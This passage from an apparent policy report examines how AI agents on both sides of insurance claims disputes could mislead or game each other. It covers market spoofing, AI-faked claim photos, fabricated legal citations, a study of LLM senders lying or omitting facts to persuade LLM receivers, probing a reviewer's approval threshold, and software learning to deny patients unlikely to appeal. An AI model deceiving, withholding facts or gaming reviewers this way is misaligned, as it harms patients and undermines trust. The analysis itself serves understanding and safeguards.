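A shared contractor is a more likely route to uniform treatment. In July 2026, an antitrust complaint accused MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators of holding down payments for out-of-network care (Romero, 2026, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*). The complaint also alleges that the effects reached insurers that never used MultiPlan. The allegations concern payments rather than denials, and a shared pricing service could align what insurers pay even if none of their software learned anything.

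## Can one side's agent mislead or game the other's?

Anyone who learns how a program reacts can try to fool it. In financial markets, for example, traders who spoof mislead other programs about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Claims agents can be fooled in similar ways because they rely on photographs, records and letters that the other side supplies.

### A spoofing case from the copper market

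For about ten weeks in 2011, Michael Coscia, who ran a New Jersey trading firm, used two specially written programs to spoof futures markets, including those for copper, gold and currencies. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit appeals decision that upheld his conviction, describes one round of copper trading. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These orders made demand seem to be rising, and his five contracts sold at 32755.

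He then did the same in reverse. He bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts, and he canceled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned him the smallest possible price step on five contracts. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, or about $3 for each of his more than 450,000 large orders.

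Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean that they should provoke a reaction from other algorithms. The program canceled the orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as anyone began to fill them. A trader at one competing firm estimated that the firm had probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars.

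Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded on them. That was true of each order, but the pattern across them exposed the spoofing. On one exchange, about 52% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.5% of his large ones. He received three years in prison in the first federal prosecution under a 2010 ban on spoofing, according to *High-Frequency Trader Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Disrupting Futures Market* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois).

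Spoofing is profitable because a false order costs almost nothing and other programs treat it as evidence. The same is true of a false document in a claim, except that the document has to fool only one reviewer and stays in the file, where an investigator can find it years later.

### Altered photographs

British motor, home and travel insurers have published some of the clearest examples of fabricated evidence. Aviva (2026) reports a growing number of claims that rely on AI-generated images and altered documents, particularly in motor insurance. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* lists claims that the insurer's staff caught. One claimant used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged, and another claimed twice for the same damaged car using different number plates. Others added damage in Photoshop or copied pictures of broken luggage from the internet. Because this kind of fraud was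 already possible without AI, AI has mostly made it easier.

Neither Aviva nor Admiral counts AI-made evidence separately. Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, but much of the fraud it describes is ordinary exaggeration of repair costs and injuries. Admiral detected 71% more fraud by value that year, which it attributes partly to better detection. UK insurers found 12% more fraudulent claims in 2024 than in 2023, but the total value of those claims rose by only 2%, to £1.16 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). The average detected fraud therefore shrank by about 9%, which suggests an increase in small exaggerations rather than in elaborate fakes.

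That could change if people act on what they tell pollsters. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, 55% of Gen Z consumers and 49% of millennials said there was at least some chance they would slightly alter a photo or document for a claim, compared with 12% of baby boomers. But Verisk sells fraud-detection tools to insurers, and people's answers to such questions are a poor guide to what they will do.

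Fakes that become public are also likely to be the careless ones. *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026) describes a driver who claimed that ice from a police car had damaged his car. His photograph still carried an AI watermark, and officers found no damage on his car. We can't tell from such cases how many better fakes insurers have paid for.

Comparable examples from health insurance are hard to find. The closest are the untested accusations, described earlier, that some high-volume filers certified ineligible bills or fabricated negotiation documents.

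### Invented citations

Language models sometimes make up sources, which can mislead the other side even when nobody intends it. This has happened on both sides of insurance lawsuits. State Farm's lawyers admitted that AI had generated fake cases in their filings against a former Los Angeles homeowner, whose lawyers had found the fakes, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a coverage dispute because of "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

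No documented example of invented citations in an appeal to an insurer appears to be public, but they would be less likely to come to light there than in court, where the opposing lawyer has a paying client and a strong reason to look up every case. If an insurer received 1,200 appeals a day, each citing five medical studies, and a reviewer needed three minutes to check each study, checking them all would take 300 hours of work a day. Software can quickly confirm that a study exists, but establishing that it supports the treatment takes longer.

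### How verification affects persuasion

Since checking is expensive, a reviewer has to choose what to check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how well AI agents make that choice. In its game, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a case, each scored from 0 to 4, and writes a message about them. A receiver then estimates every score. Half of the facts are checkable, such as whether the clinical records are complete, and the rest are not, such as how badly an illness limits the patient. The receiver loses points for each check and can make only two to eight, depending on the version of the game.

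The sender earns points when the receiver gets some facts right and rates others highly, whether or not those ratings are accurate. It can leave facts out, and it loses points for each one it states. Some checks are unreliable, but the sender loses its entire reward for persuasion if a reliable one contradicts it. Five models played both roles in three settings: a job application, a medical insurance claim and a used-car sale. Each of the 25 pairings played 90 games with 12 facts and apparently another 90 with 24.

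Models that were good at persuading as senders were often poor at judging as receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second as a sender and fourth as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked first as a receiver and fourth as a sender. Five models are too few to show a general rule, but a hospital and an insurer could reasonably choose different models for their jobs.

GPT-4.1-mini was by far the worst receiver because it overspent on checks, not because senders fooled it more often. In the 12-fact version, its estimates were as accurate as GPT-5-mini's, but it spent nearly four times as much on checks, and they cost more than its accuracy earned. An insurer that demands proof of everything could make the same mistake, though claimants would bear part of the cost.

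Receivers also rejected true statements. Facts that senders reported truthfully but GPT-5-mini got wrong made up 22% of the total, weighted by importance, compared with 11% to 14% for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini. GPT-5-mini was still the second-best receiver overall, so an insurer that chose its agent by overall score could end up with one that often rejects true statements from patients.

To isolate the effect of verification, Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing, Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. When the receiver could check nothing and statements were free, the sender lied far more, and the receiver became more suspicious and less accurate. Because two things changed at once, the lack of checks may not explain all of the extra lying. When the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped lying but left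 out unfavorable facts instead. A claims reviewer who checks only what an appeal letter contains would miss similar omissions.

Better targeting can reduce spending on checks. The researchers added statistics to Grok's instructions showing which facts the most successful receivers had checked. In the 24-fact version, Grok then spent about 19% less on checks without losing accuracy.

The insurance setting was an abstract game with insurance labels, and the receiver could not ask the sender questions. Senders were also told to persuade, so the results show what agents can do when deception benefits them, but not how often real claims agents deceive. The study excluded text hidden in documents to manipulate the software that reads them, which is another risk for any agent that accepts files from the other side.

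### Why asking for more proof hurts honest claimants

In *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), the law firm Debevoise lists several defenses against fake images. Insurers can ask for more photographs, the original image files or live video, or send someone to inspect in person. The firm also warns that insurers who overcorrect will delay or deny legitimate claims.

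Each defense requires something that an honest claimant may not have. An original file can record when and where someone took a photograph, but messaging apps often strip out that information, and a driver whose phone broke in the crash may have no original. Live video can't show a roof leak that a family has already repaired. A visit needs no original file, but the damage must still be there, and the visit may take weeks to arrange.

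Software that looks for fakes has a different weakness, because it can flag more genuine photographs than fake ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims include a fake photograph, and the software catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine photographs. It flags 180 fakes and 490 genuine photographs, so 73% of the flagged claimants are honest. Those 490 people face a delay if the insurer rechecks flagged claims, or a refusal if it treats a flag as proof.

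Some investigators think genuine claim footage is already being dismissed as AI-generated. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reported this concern from Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at the firm. Doubts about images can also give a dishonest claimant an excuse. A British man who pleaded guilty in 2025 to a fraud involving a forged police report and altered bank statements had blamed deepfakes, according to Insurance Business' *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer*.

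### Learning what a reviewer accepts

An agent can game an automated reviewer without forging anything if it can work out what the reviewer accepts. Suppose the reviewer approves any request that scores above a secret threshold between 0 and 100. An agent submits a request that scores 50. If the insurer denies it, the agent tries 75, and by halving the range each time it finds the threshold in about seven attempts. Real reviewers weigh many facts and don't reveal scores, so an agent would need far more attempts. But a company that files for thousands of patients makes those attempts in its ordinary work, and each specific reason the insurer gives for a denial shortens the search.

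Strategic classification, a theory that Moritz Hardt and others set out in 2016, describes how applicants respond when they know the threshold for approval. In its simplest form, each applicant has a true score x, and the reviewer approves scores of at least t. Approval is worth B to the applicant, and each extra point costs c. Adding points doesn't change whether the applicant deserves approval. An applicant below the threshold gains by raising their score to t whenever c(t − x) is less than B, which means whenever they are within B/c points of it.

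Suppose patients with a true score of 60 or more should get a treatment. If approval is worth $500 to a patient and raising a score by one point costs $50, it is worth paying for up to ten points, so a threshold of 60 lets in patients with true scores as low as 50. The insurer can respond by raising the threshold to 70. That keeps out patients who don't qualify, but a patient with a true score of 65 must now spend $250 to get a treatment her plan already owed her.

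If AI cuts the cost to $10 a point, applicants can add 50 points, and the insurer would need a threshold of 110 on a scale that stops at 100. Even with a threshold of 100, people with true scores as low as 50 get through. A patient whose small clinic doesn't have the software still pays $50 a point, so she needs a true score of 90. Raising the threshold to counter AI-written requests would then mainly hurt people who don't use AI.

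In the model, every change in the score counts as gaming, even when it comes from adding a missing test result that gives the reviewer better information. Keeping the threshold secret makes gaming harder but has a similar drawback, because honest patients have to guess which documents they need.

There appears to be no documented case of an agent deliberately probing an insurer's software. But providers have long adjusted to payment rules without AI. Wang and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that when Medicare changed its prices for diagnoses, hospitals responded by changing their codes rather than treating more patients. In Wang and colleagues' own simulation, hospital coders similarly weigh the extra payment from a code against the expected penalty from an audit. Such responses to payment rules could also explain some of the recent rise in coding intensity.

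### Denying the people least likely to appeal

An insurer could also game its members by predicting who will accept a denial. No public evidence shows that any insurer does this, but insurers know which members have appealed before, and they save money on denials that nobody contests.

The public allegations are vaguer. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers advise that policyholders who sue should demand the data used to train the insurer's AI, because "payout-optimizing software" may support a claim of bad faith. This is advice about what to look for, and such software could reduce payouts without predicting appeals. The tools described earlier, which vendors advertise openly, predict whether an appeal will succeed or how providers and arbitrators behave, not which patients will give up.

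The practice would become more tempting as more patients used AI agents. In the earlier example of a wrongly denied $100 claim, the insurer saved $95 if the patient did not appeal and lost $15 on average if she did. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such patients have agents that always appeal, and the other 100 never appeal. Denying all 1,000 claims costs the insurer a net $4,000, so the agents appear to protect even the patients without them. But if the insurer can identify the 100 patients without agents, it can deny only their claims and save $9,500.

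Software might learn to game the other side without anyone asking it to. If an insurer trained a model to treat every denial that stood as correct, denials of patients who seldom appeal would usually count as correct even when they were wrong, and the model could deny similar patients more often. The insurer might not notice, because few of the model's denials would be overturned on appeal.

Patients could defend themselves by appealing every denial, so that the insurer could no longer target patients who are unlikely to appeal. But many of the extra appeals would be weak, and the woman waiting for back surgery would be in the same queue.

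## Would circuit breakers work in claims disputes?

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges have used such rules since 1988, with mixed results. In claims disputes, the most promising version would stop insurers from using software to deny a particular treatment when too many of those denials turn out to be wrong, while people continued to decide requests. A pause on appeals would be much harder to defend, because patients would go without treatment or payment until it ended.

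### How markets pause trading

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors. They stop it for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

Another rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual shares and funds. It sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $50 and its band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

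The 15-second wait prevents many needless pauses. Moise and Flaherty (2017) reported in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that most prices that reached the edge of their band moved away before the 15 seconds ran out. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier band. Some of those pauses may have been false alarms, or they may have given buyers time to come back.

Other controls act on a single firm before its orders reach an exchange. The SEC's market access rule (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. With few exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks. Markets Media reported that after Knight Capital's failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago listed further controls that could have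 reduced the loss, including caps on the number of orders in a given period, limits on holdings and losses, and a "kill switch" that stops all of a firm's trading.

Such controls work only if firms have the right ones and set them well. The SEC faulted Knight for having no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Another firm set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective" and disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*. One practitioner quoted in Markets Media's *Market-Wide Risks Dissected* agreed that systems should test whether orders are reasonable, but asked, "what is reasonable?" Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked even kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

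### What happened when trading stopped

The best-known success of a circuit breaker is the five-second pause in E-mini futures during the Flash Crash. It began at 2:45:28 p.m., when the price was at its lowest point of the day. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but could not trade (IFM, 2011). Regulators found that selling pressure then eased and more buyers appeared, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with starting the recovery.

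CME Group had reason to praise its own software, and a single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it. A pause triggered by a very steep fall will often come just before a rebound anyway. The pause also covered only futures and did not prevent shares from selling for a penny. The market-wide circuit breaker for shares, which then tracked the Dow Jones index, was never triggered. The index fell about 9%, short of the 10% threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021).

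On August 24, 2015, the problem was too many pauses. Share prices dropped sharply at the opening, and exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). One financial adviser said his clients lost $5.5 million in three minutes. His orders to sell after a 15% fall had gone through at prices 30% down.

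The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds. Ninety had at least one trading pause, about 50 had more than four, and one had 11. Exchanges twice paused trading in one fund that tracks the S&P 500. Between the two pauses, the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size. The gap for E-mini futures, which track the same index, was only about 50% wider than usual, so uncertainty about the 500 companies can't explain why the fund's gap grew so much.

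The pauses probably made it harder for market makers to do their job of comparing a fund's price with the prices of the shares it holds. The fund company BlackRock argued, in a paper that Hedge Fund Alpha reposted, that the price bands were suited to trouble in a single security rather than hundreds of simultaneous pauses. But the pauses were also a symptom of a jump in trading volume combined with a loss of liquidity, according to Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*.

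The market-wide breaker did not trip that day either, because it relied on an index based partly on old prices. Many stocks had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, so the S&P 500 still used their prices from the previous Friday. The index showed a 5.2% fall, while the largest fund tracking it was down 7.8%, according to an SEC research note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

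In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days. On three of them, the S&P 500 fell 7% within six minutes of the opening, and on March 16 it took one second. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and the New York Stock Exchange agreed in a Federal Register filing. Every stock in the index resumed trading within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and prices became steadier.

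The evidence of harm is slight, but the evidence of benefit is weak too. Prices usually become steadier after the first minutes of the day, so three of the four mornings might have calmed down anyway. The index also reached a lower point after every halt. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the finance professor Hui Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them.

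### How a pause can cause a rush

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On January 4, the first trading day under the new rule, the market reached both limits, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it reached both again, and the whole trading day lasted 30 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*).

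The likely cause is the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to act before a halt. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't sell during a halt, however bad the news gets, so they sell early as the market nears the limit. Their sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives other investors more reason to sell. In China, the limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell before the market closed for the day.

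*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the same study, compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. In the model, the breaker made prices more volatile near the limit and made the market more likely to reach it. E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 fit the model. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a limit, and volatility rose faster the closer the market came. However, a market near the limit has also just had bad news, so the breaker's effect is hard to isolate.

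The New York Stock Exchange disputes that the current US limits have a magnet effect. On March 11, 2020, the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and recovered without reaching the 7% limit, and on March 16 it fell 12.18% without reaching the 13% limit. Two near misses can't rule out the effect, which would only make reaching a limit more likely. If the effect is real, designers who rely on records from before a breaker existed will underestimate how often it will stop activity.

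A similar rush could happen in claims. Suppose an insurer stops accepting appeals whenever 30,000 are waiting. The backlog is 25,000 and grows by 200 a day, so the limit is 25 days away. Patients have months to appeal, so there are always many denials that nobody has appealed yet. If AI agents respond to the approaching limit by appealing an extra 800 of those denials a day, the pause begins in five days instead. People without an agent are the most likely not to have filed by then.

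The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that a halt based on volatility rather than the price level would reduce the magnet effect. Chen advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working. For claims, that would mean checking whether denials are wrong instead of counting open disputes.

### What a claims breaker could measure

No regulator appears to have tried an automatic circuit breaker on insurance denials, so the design has to start from figures that insurers already collect or could easily collect.

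| Measure | How soon it changes | What could make it misleading | What to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate for one service | The same day | A batch of weak requests | Software's part in denials |
| Share of appeals that succeed | Weeks or months later | Who appeals, and how strictly the insurer judges appeals | Software's part in denials |
| Filings by one company | The same day | A real increase in bad denials | A faulty filing agent |
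| Backlog of appeals | Days or weeks later | An insurer with too few reviewers | New cases for the slow reviewer |

A backlog is the worst reason to pause appeals, because an insurer could reduce the number of appeals it receives by cutting staff until a backlog formed.

Filing counts can help catch faulty software. If a clinic has received 200 denials this month and its agent submits 4,000 appeals, comparing the two numbers would show that something has gone wrong. Knight lacked this check. Whoever runs the filing system could stop the agent and still let the clinic appeal by hand. The insurer should not have that power, because it saves money when appeals stop.

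### A worked example for automated denials

A breaker on denials needs more care. Insurers report that people make the final decision, so "automated denials" here includes denials that software recommends and a person signs. Apart from the published appeal rates, the numbers in this example are invented.

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 requests a month for back scans and denies 1,000. It normally reverses about 40% of the denials that patients appeal, similar to the 43% that KFF found for large HealthCare.gov insurers in 2025. Its circuit breaker stops automated denials of back scans if at least 55% of the latest batch of appeals succeed.

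Larger batches of appeals would greatly reduce false alarms. With 20 appeals in each batch, a normal month would set off the breaker 13% of the time, so an insurer that checked 200 services every month would have about 25 false alarms a month. With 100 appeals in each batch, the rate drops below 0.2%, or about four false alarms a year across all 200 services. The larger batch would still catch 99% of faults that raised the share of successful appeals to 65%.

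Collecting 100 appeals can take a long time, however. If patients appealed 11.5% of the denials, as in Medicare Advantage in 2024, the insurer would have 100 in less than a month. At 0.3%, the rate for denied claims in HealthCare.gov plans, that would take almost three years. Agents that make appealing easier would therefore help the breaker work sooner.

The same agents could also stop it from working, because the share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals. Assume that reviewers reverse 90% of wrong denials and 10% of correct ones. Assume also that, without agents, 30% of wrongly denied patients and 5% of correctly denied patients appeal. The table shows the share of appeals that succeed before and after a fault triples the proportion of wrong denials.

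| Who appeals | 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong | 300 of 1,000 denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients, mostly those with strong cases | 42% | 68% |
| Agents, against every denial | 18% | 34% |

When only some patients appeal, the fault pushes the figure past 55% and the breaker stops the denials. When agents appeal everything, the same fault leaves the figure at 34%, lower than in a normal month without agents. The insurer would have to lower the limit as appeals became more common, and it could easily get the timing wrong. US exchanges have had a similar difficulty with their market-wide limits, which they first set at falls of 12% and 19% and have since lowered, raised and lowered again.

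The insurer also decides the first round of appeals. If reversing a denial brought the breaker closer to tripping, the insurer would have a reason to uphold bad denials. Counting only decisions by independent reviewers would remove that incentive, but few such decisions exist outside Medicare Advantage. The breaker should also ignore reversals that happened because the patient sent in a missing document, since these are weak evidence of whether the software worked.

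A random sample of all denials would be a better measure because it would not depend on who appeals. Suppose independent clinicians checked 200 of the 1,000 denials each month. They would find about 20 wrong ones in a normal month and about 60 after the fault. A limit of 34 would catch the fault almost every time, with a false alarm in about 0.2% of normal months. But doing this for 200 services would require 40,000 checks a month, so insurers would probably have to sample only the services they deny most often.

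### A faster alarm and how to trick it

Appeals and samples both take time. A patient may appeal five months after a denial and wait another month for the answer, so the breaker could be measuring software that the insurer has since replaced. The S&P 500 was similarly out of date on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, when it used Friday's prices.

The denial rate responds much faster. The insurer receives 500 requests for back scans each working day and normally denies about 50. A rise to 80, or 16%, would almost never happen by chance, so an alarm at that level could catch a disastrous software update within a day. But it would miss subtler faults, such as the one in the table, which would raise the denial rate only from 10% to about 13% if the insurer still made its 900 correct denials a month.

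The claimant side could also set off this alarm deliberately. Adding 36 hopeless requests to a normal day would push the denial rate past 16%. If the insurer then had to approve everything, a company with a large batch of weak requests would gain a lot from sending 36 hopeless ones first. A faulty template at a software vendor could also set off the alarm by accident.

An unusual denial rate should therefore trigger only a short check, much as a share price has 15 seconds to move away from the edge of its band before trading pauses. Staff could review a few dozen of the day's denials and decide whether to stop the software for longer. The alarm's limit would need to be fixed or based on a long period. If the alarm compared each day only with the previous few, a gradually worsening fault could go unnoticed, as the selling did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

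### Who gains from a pause

When an exchange stops trading, sellers keep their shares and buyers keep their money. A pause in a claims dispute affects the two sides less equally. If the patient hasn't been treated yet, stopping everything leaves them without care while the insurer keeps its money. The effect of a pause depends on which side has to stop and what happens to requests that arrive during it.

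Pausing denials helps patients and providers, while pausing appeals helps insurers. A 2023 suspension of federal arbitration had the second effect. On August 4, after a Texas court struck down some of the arbitration rules, the government suspended the whole process, including new filings, Diagnostic Imaging (2023) reported. It began accepting some single disputes again on October 6, according to the College of American Pathologists' *CMS Partially Reopens Independent Dispute Resolution Process Portal*. Disputes that combined many bills had to wait until December 15, when officials also extended the filing deadlines, as the American Hospital Association's *CMS reopens No Surprises Act dispute resolution portal to all disputes* explains. Without the extension, some providers could have lost their right to arbitration during a pause they did not cause. Even with it, insurers kept the disputed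 money for several more months.

An earlier pause, in February 2023, stopped only the decisions. The advocacy group Action4Health warned in *Regulators Must Restart Federal IDR Process Immediately* (2023) of a "meltdown" of the health care system. The meltdown did not happen, but those disputes were over payment for care that patients had already received. A patient waiting for approval of back surgery could get worse during a pause of the same length.

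A breaker on denials therefore needs a default, a rule for what happens to each request during the pause. The simplest default is to approve everything. In the example, a two-week pause would cover 5,000 requests for back scans. At $1,000 each, the insurer would pay about $450,000 for 450 scans that the plan doesn't cover, and about 190 patients would get scans that the faulty system would have wrongly refused. That may be worth the money for a low-risk test, but approving everything would be a poor default for back surgery, which costs far more and can injure a patient who didn't need it.

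For such treatments, the software could continue to approve clear cases, and a person could decide each remaining request without seeing the software's recommendation. If the software approved 4,000 of the 5,000 scan requests and each of the other 1,000 took a person 20 minutes, the insurer would need about four full-time reviewers for the two weeks. But if a supplier's faulty update stopped automated denials for 50 services with as many requests each, the insurer would need more than 200. A similar problem arose on August 24, 2015, when a safeguard meant for one security at a time had to handle hundreds.

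If there were too few reviewers, patients would be left waiting again, so the pause would also need a deadline after which the insurer must approve the request. Current law generally sets no such deadline. The rule would need exceptions for dangerous treatments, and urgent requests should be reviewed first.

Bills for completed treatment are easier to handle because payments can be corrected later. If an insurer's downcoding software appeared faulty, the insurer could pay the billed codes during the pause and recover any overpayments afterward. A small practice would prefer that to waiting for its income, though it might struggle to repay a large sum. Once the insurer has found the fault, it should also review the denials and payment cuts made before the pause. Unlike exchanges, which rarely cancel trades, an insurer can reopen every decision that relied on the faulty rule.

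### The arbitrators that had to stop taking cases

In the closest real precedent in medical payment disputes, officials paused arbitrators rather than insurers or providers. When federal arbitration had a large backlog, they stopped the most backlogged arbitrators from accepting new disputes until those arbitrators had cleared their old ones. Providers could still file, and their disputes could go to other arbitrators. The paused arbitrators couldn't earn fees from new disputes until they caught up, which gave them a strong reason to do so.

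Delays then fell sharply. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Labor, and the Treasury reported that the share of open disputes more than 30 business days old fell from 69% at the start of 2025 to 34% in July. The total number of open disputes also fell, from more than 600,000 to 363,099, so the number of old disputes dropped by about 70%, from roughly 414,000 to 123,000.

It is unclear how much of this the pauses achieved, because officials made the other changes described earlier over the same period. Their account does not give the size of backlog that led to a pause, the number of arbitrators paused or the length of the pauses. Officials also seem to have decided case by case, so the pauses were a circuit breaker only in a loose sense. The pauses did not reduce filings, which kept rising, and experts expect the recent cut in the government's fee to make the backlog grow again,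 according to HFMA's *Dispute resolution likely to be more disruptive*.

State regulators could apply the idea to the independent organizations that review denials by sending new cases to those with time to decide them. This works only while some reviewers have spare capacity. It can't work for the first round of appeals, because a patient can make that appeal only to her own insurer.

A regulator could instead stop a badly backlogged insurer from issuing automated denials until it had caught up on appeals. That would slow new disputes while still letting patients appeal, and it would give the insurer a reason to hire reviewers. But companies that file in bulk could deliberately trigger the pause by sending thousands of weak appeals, so the rule would also need some limit on mass filing.

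## Would delays, fees and limits on bulk filing work?

A regulator who wants less mass filing can make filers wait, charge them, or limit how many cases they combine. Stock exchanges use similar tools, but mainly against traders who compete to be millionths of a second faster. Such small differences in speed don't matter in claims disputes. The problem is the number of filings, and a delay on its own mostly postpones them. Fees are more promising if they fall on losing cases rather than on every case, although the evidence from federal arbitration is thin.

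### The race to act first

Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at $10.02 when public news makes it worth $10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, and nine other fast firms send messages to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race nine times out of ten. The firm that beats it earns three cents a share because its message arrived first, even though all ten firms had the same news.

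*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames this quote sniping on the design of continuous trading. Market makers recover their losses by widening the spread, so ordinary investors end up paying for the race to trade faster. Trading firms also spend heavily on speed. One company laid a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. The paper measured brief price gaps between E-mini futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the profit from each gap barely changed. As in the contest model of appeals, the firms' extra spending did not increase the profit they were competing for.

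*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured the size of the race using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. A typical large company's shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the average prize was only about £2, but they made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms won more than 80% of them. The paper estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is rough because it extends one exchange's results to many others.

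### Delays and batch auctions

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that reduces the advantage of acting fast or often. The best known is at IEX, a US stock exchange that sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX's own computers receive other exchanges' prices without this delay, so they can reprice certain waiting orders before a fast trader's order arrives to exploit the old price. An equal delay for everyone would not protect those orders, because it would not change who acts first.

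Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018) that trading costs fell after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. But IEX handles only a few percent of US share trading, so its effect on the whole market is hard to isolate. NYSE American, a sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange, copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

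Some exchanges delay only certain orders. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha added a delay of one to three milliseconds to orders that accept an existing offer, while most orders from market makers went straight through. Market makers could withdraw an offer while a buyer's order waited. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha gained but that trading costs rose across Canadian exchanges. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on overall costs. Regulators have reason to be wary of a delay that favors one side, and in 2020 the SEC rejected a similar four-millisecond delay proposed by the exchange company Cboe.

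Budish and colleagues preferred frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the trades at a single price. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which is a thousandth of the interval. If nine firms wanted the $10.02 offer, they would have to outbid each other, which would push the price toward $10.05 and protect the market maker.

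The case for these auctions is still mostly theoretical. Cboe runs them in Europe alongside continuous trading, so traders who dislike them can trade elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020, but the pandemic crash that month makes it hard to compare results before and after the switch.

### Charges for excess messages

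Exchanges have also charged traders for sending too many orders. Three countries tried this in 2012, with different results.

Canada's market regulator began charging firms for every message, including cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that messages fell by about 30% and spreads widened by 9%. Market makers had sent many of the messages to update their prices, and fewer updates meant worse prices for everyone else. Italy's exchange charged only firms that sent more than 100 orders for each completed trade, but Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity*, found that liquidity fell there too.

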